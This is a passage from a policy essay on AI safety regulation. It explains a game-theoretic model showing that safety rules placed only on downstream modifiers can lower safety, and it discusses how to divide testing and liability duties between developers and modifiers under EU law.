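Placing a safety rule on modifiers alone may make the original developer less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two businesses. A developer builds a general model and gives it a level of safety β₀. A specialist then adapts it and can raise the level to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the developer receives a share δ of the revenue. In the simplest version, the two profits are:

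developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs, which rise faster and faster as each party does more. The developer moves first and knows how the specialist will respond.

If the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product ends up with a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a level of at least 0.49. The rule makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist raises the level to exactly 0.49 and keeps almost no profit.

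| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example, so a badly chosen one could cut safety by almost a quarter. A strict rule for the specialist alone does raise safety, but it leaves the specialist with nothing. Regulating both parties achieves the same safety as the strict rule and makes both better off than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak specialist-only rules can backfire however revenue is divided, as long as both parties get some.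 They also found that such rules can backfire in simulations that included the product's performance as well as its safety.

The model's assumptions fit some modifiers much better than others. It assumes that the developer and specialist share revenue, as a company might with a firm that licenses its AI, but Alibaba earns nothing from the hobbyist's free upload. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly, that everyone who stays in business obeys, and that the specialist can only add safety, though real fine-tuning can remove it. Most importantly for cyberattack, it assumes that buyers pay for safety. The start-up's customers will pay for an agent that doesn't wipe their disks, but they have little reason to pay for one that a criminal can't use against someone else.

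The result is therefore a reason for concern about commercial supply chains, but it does not predict what will happen with open models in general. It is still an argument against imposing a light testing duty on start-ups while requiring nothing of the companies whose models they license.

### Dividing the duties

Original developers can pay larger claims than most modifiers, which is another reason to make them do most of the testing. Williams and colleagues warn that upstream duties could make developers too restrictive. A developer of open-weight models who fears liability for every derivative may stop publishing them, and start-ups and hobbyists would then lose their base models. Developers could still publish safely if they were liable only for failing to run a competent worst-case test or for hiding its result.

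Modifiers know things that the original developer can't. The start-up, for example, chose the hacking exercises, built the tools and decided whom to sell to. Laufer and colleagues point out that specialists could get a "free pass" for risky uses if only original developers had duties. Putting duties directly on modifiers also works when the original developer is out of reach. The Product Liability Directive makes an importer liable for a foreign manufacturer's defective product, but when people download weights directly from a hub there may be no importer to sue.

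Williams and colleagues also consider a less demanding option: leaving legislation alone and clarifying how existing liability law applies to modifiers. An authority could publish guidance that a reasonable person would run a basic cyber test before publishing a capable base model they had trained on security tasks. Courts wouldn't have to follow the guidance, but it would give them a standard and give honest modifiers a definite step to take. It wouldn't address the problem of modifiers who can't pay damages.

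Without lighter procedures, direct duties would drive small firms out. European law already has several that a legislature could extend. The AI Act limits a modifier's duties to its own changes, and its lower maximum fines for small firms could also cover model providers. Under the Product Liability Directive, a larger company that uses a small firm's software can agree not to recover damages from that firm, although victims can still sue the small firm directly. An authority could add a standard test and a short reporting form.

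These concessions make compliance cheaper and, judging by the earlier example, cost decides whether a modifier with little money tests at all. They shouldn't allow a small firm to publish a model that has failed the test, because an attacker could do as much damage with it as with the same model from a large firm.
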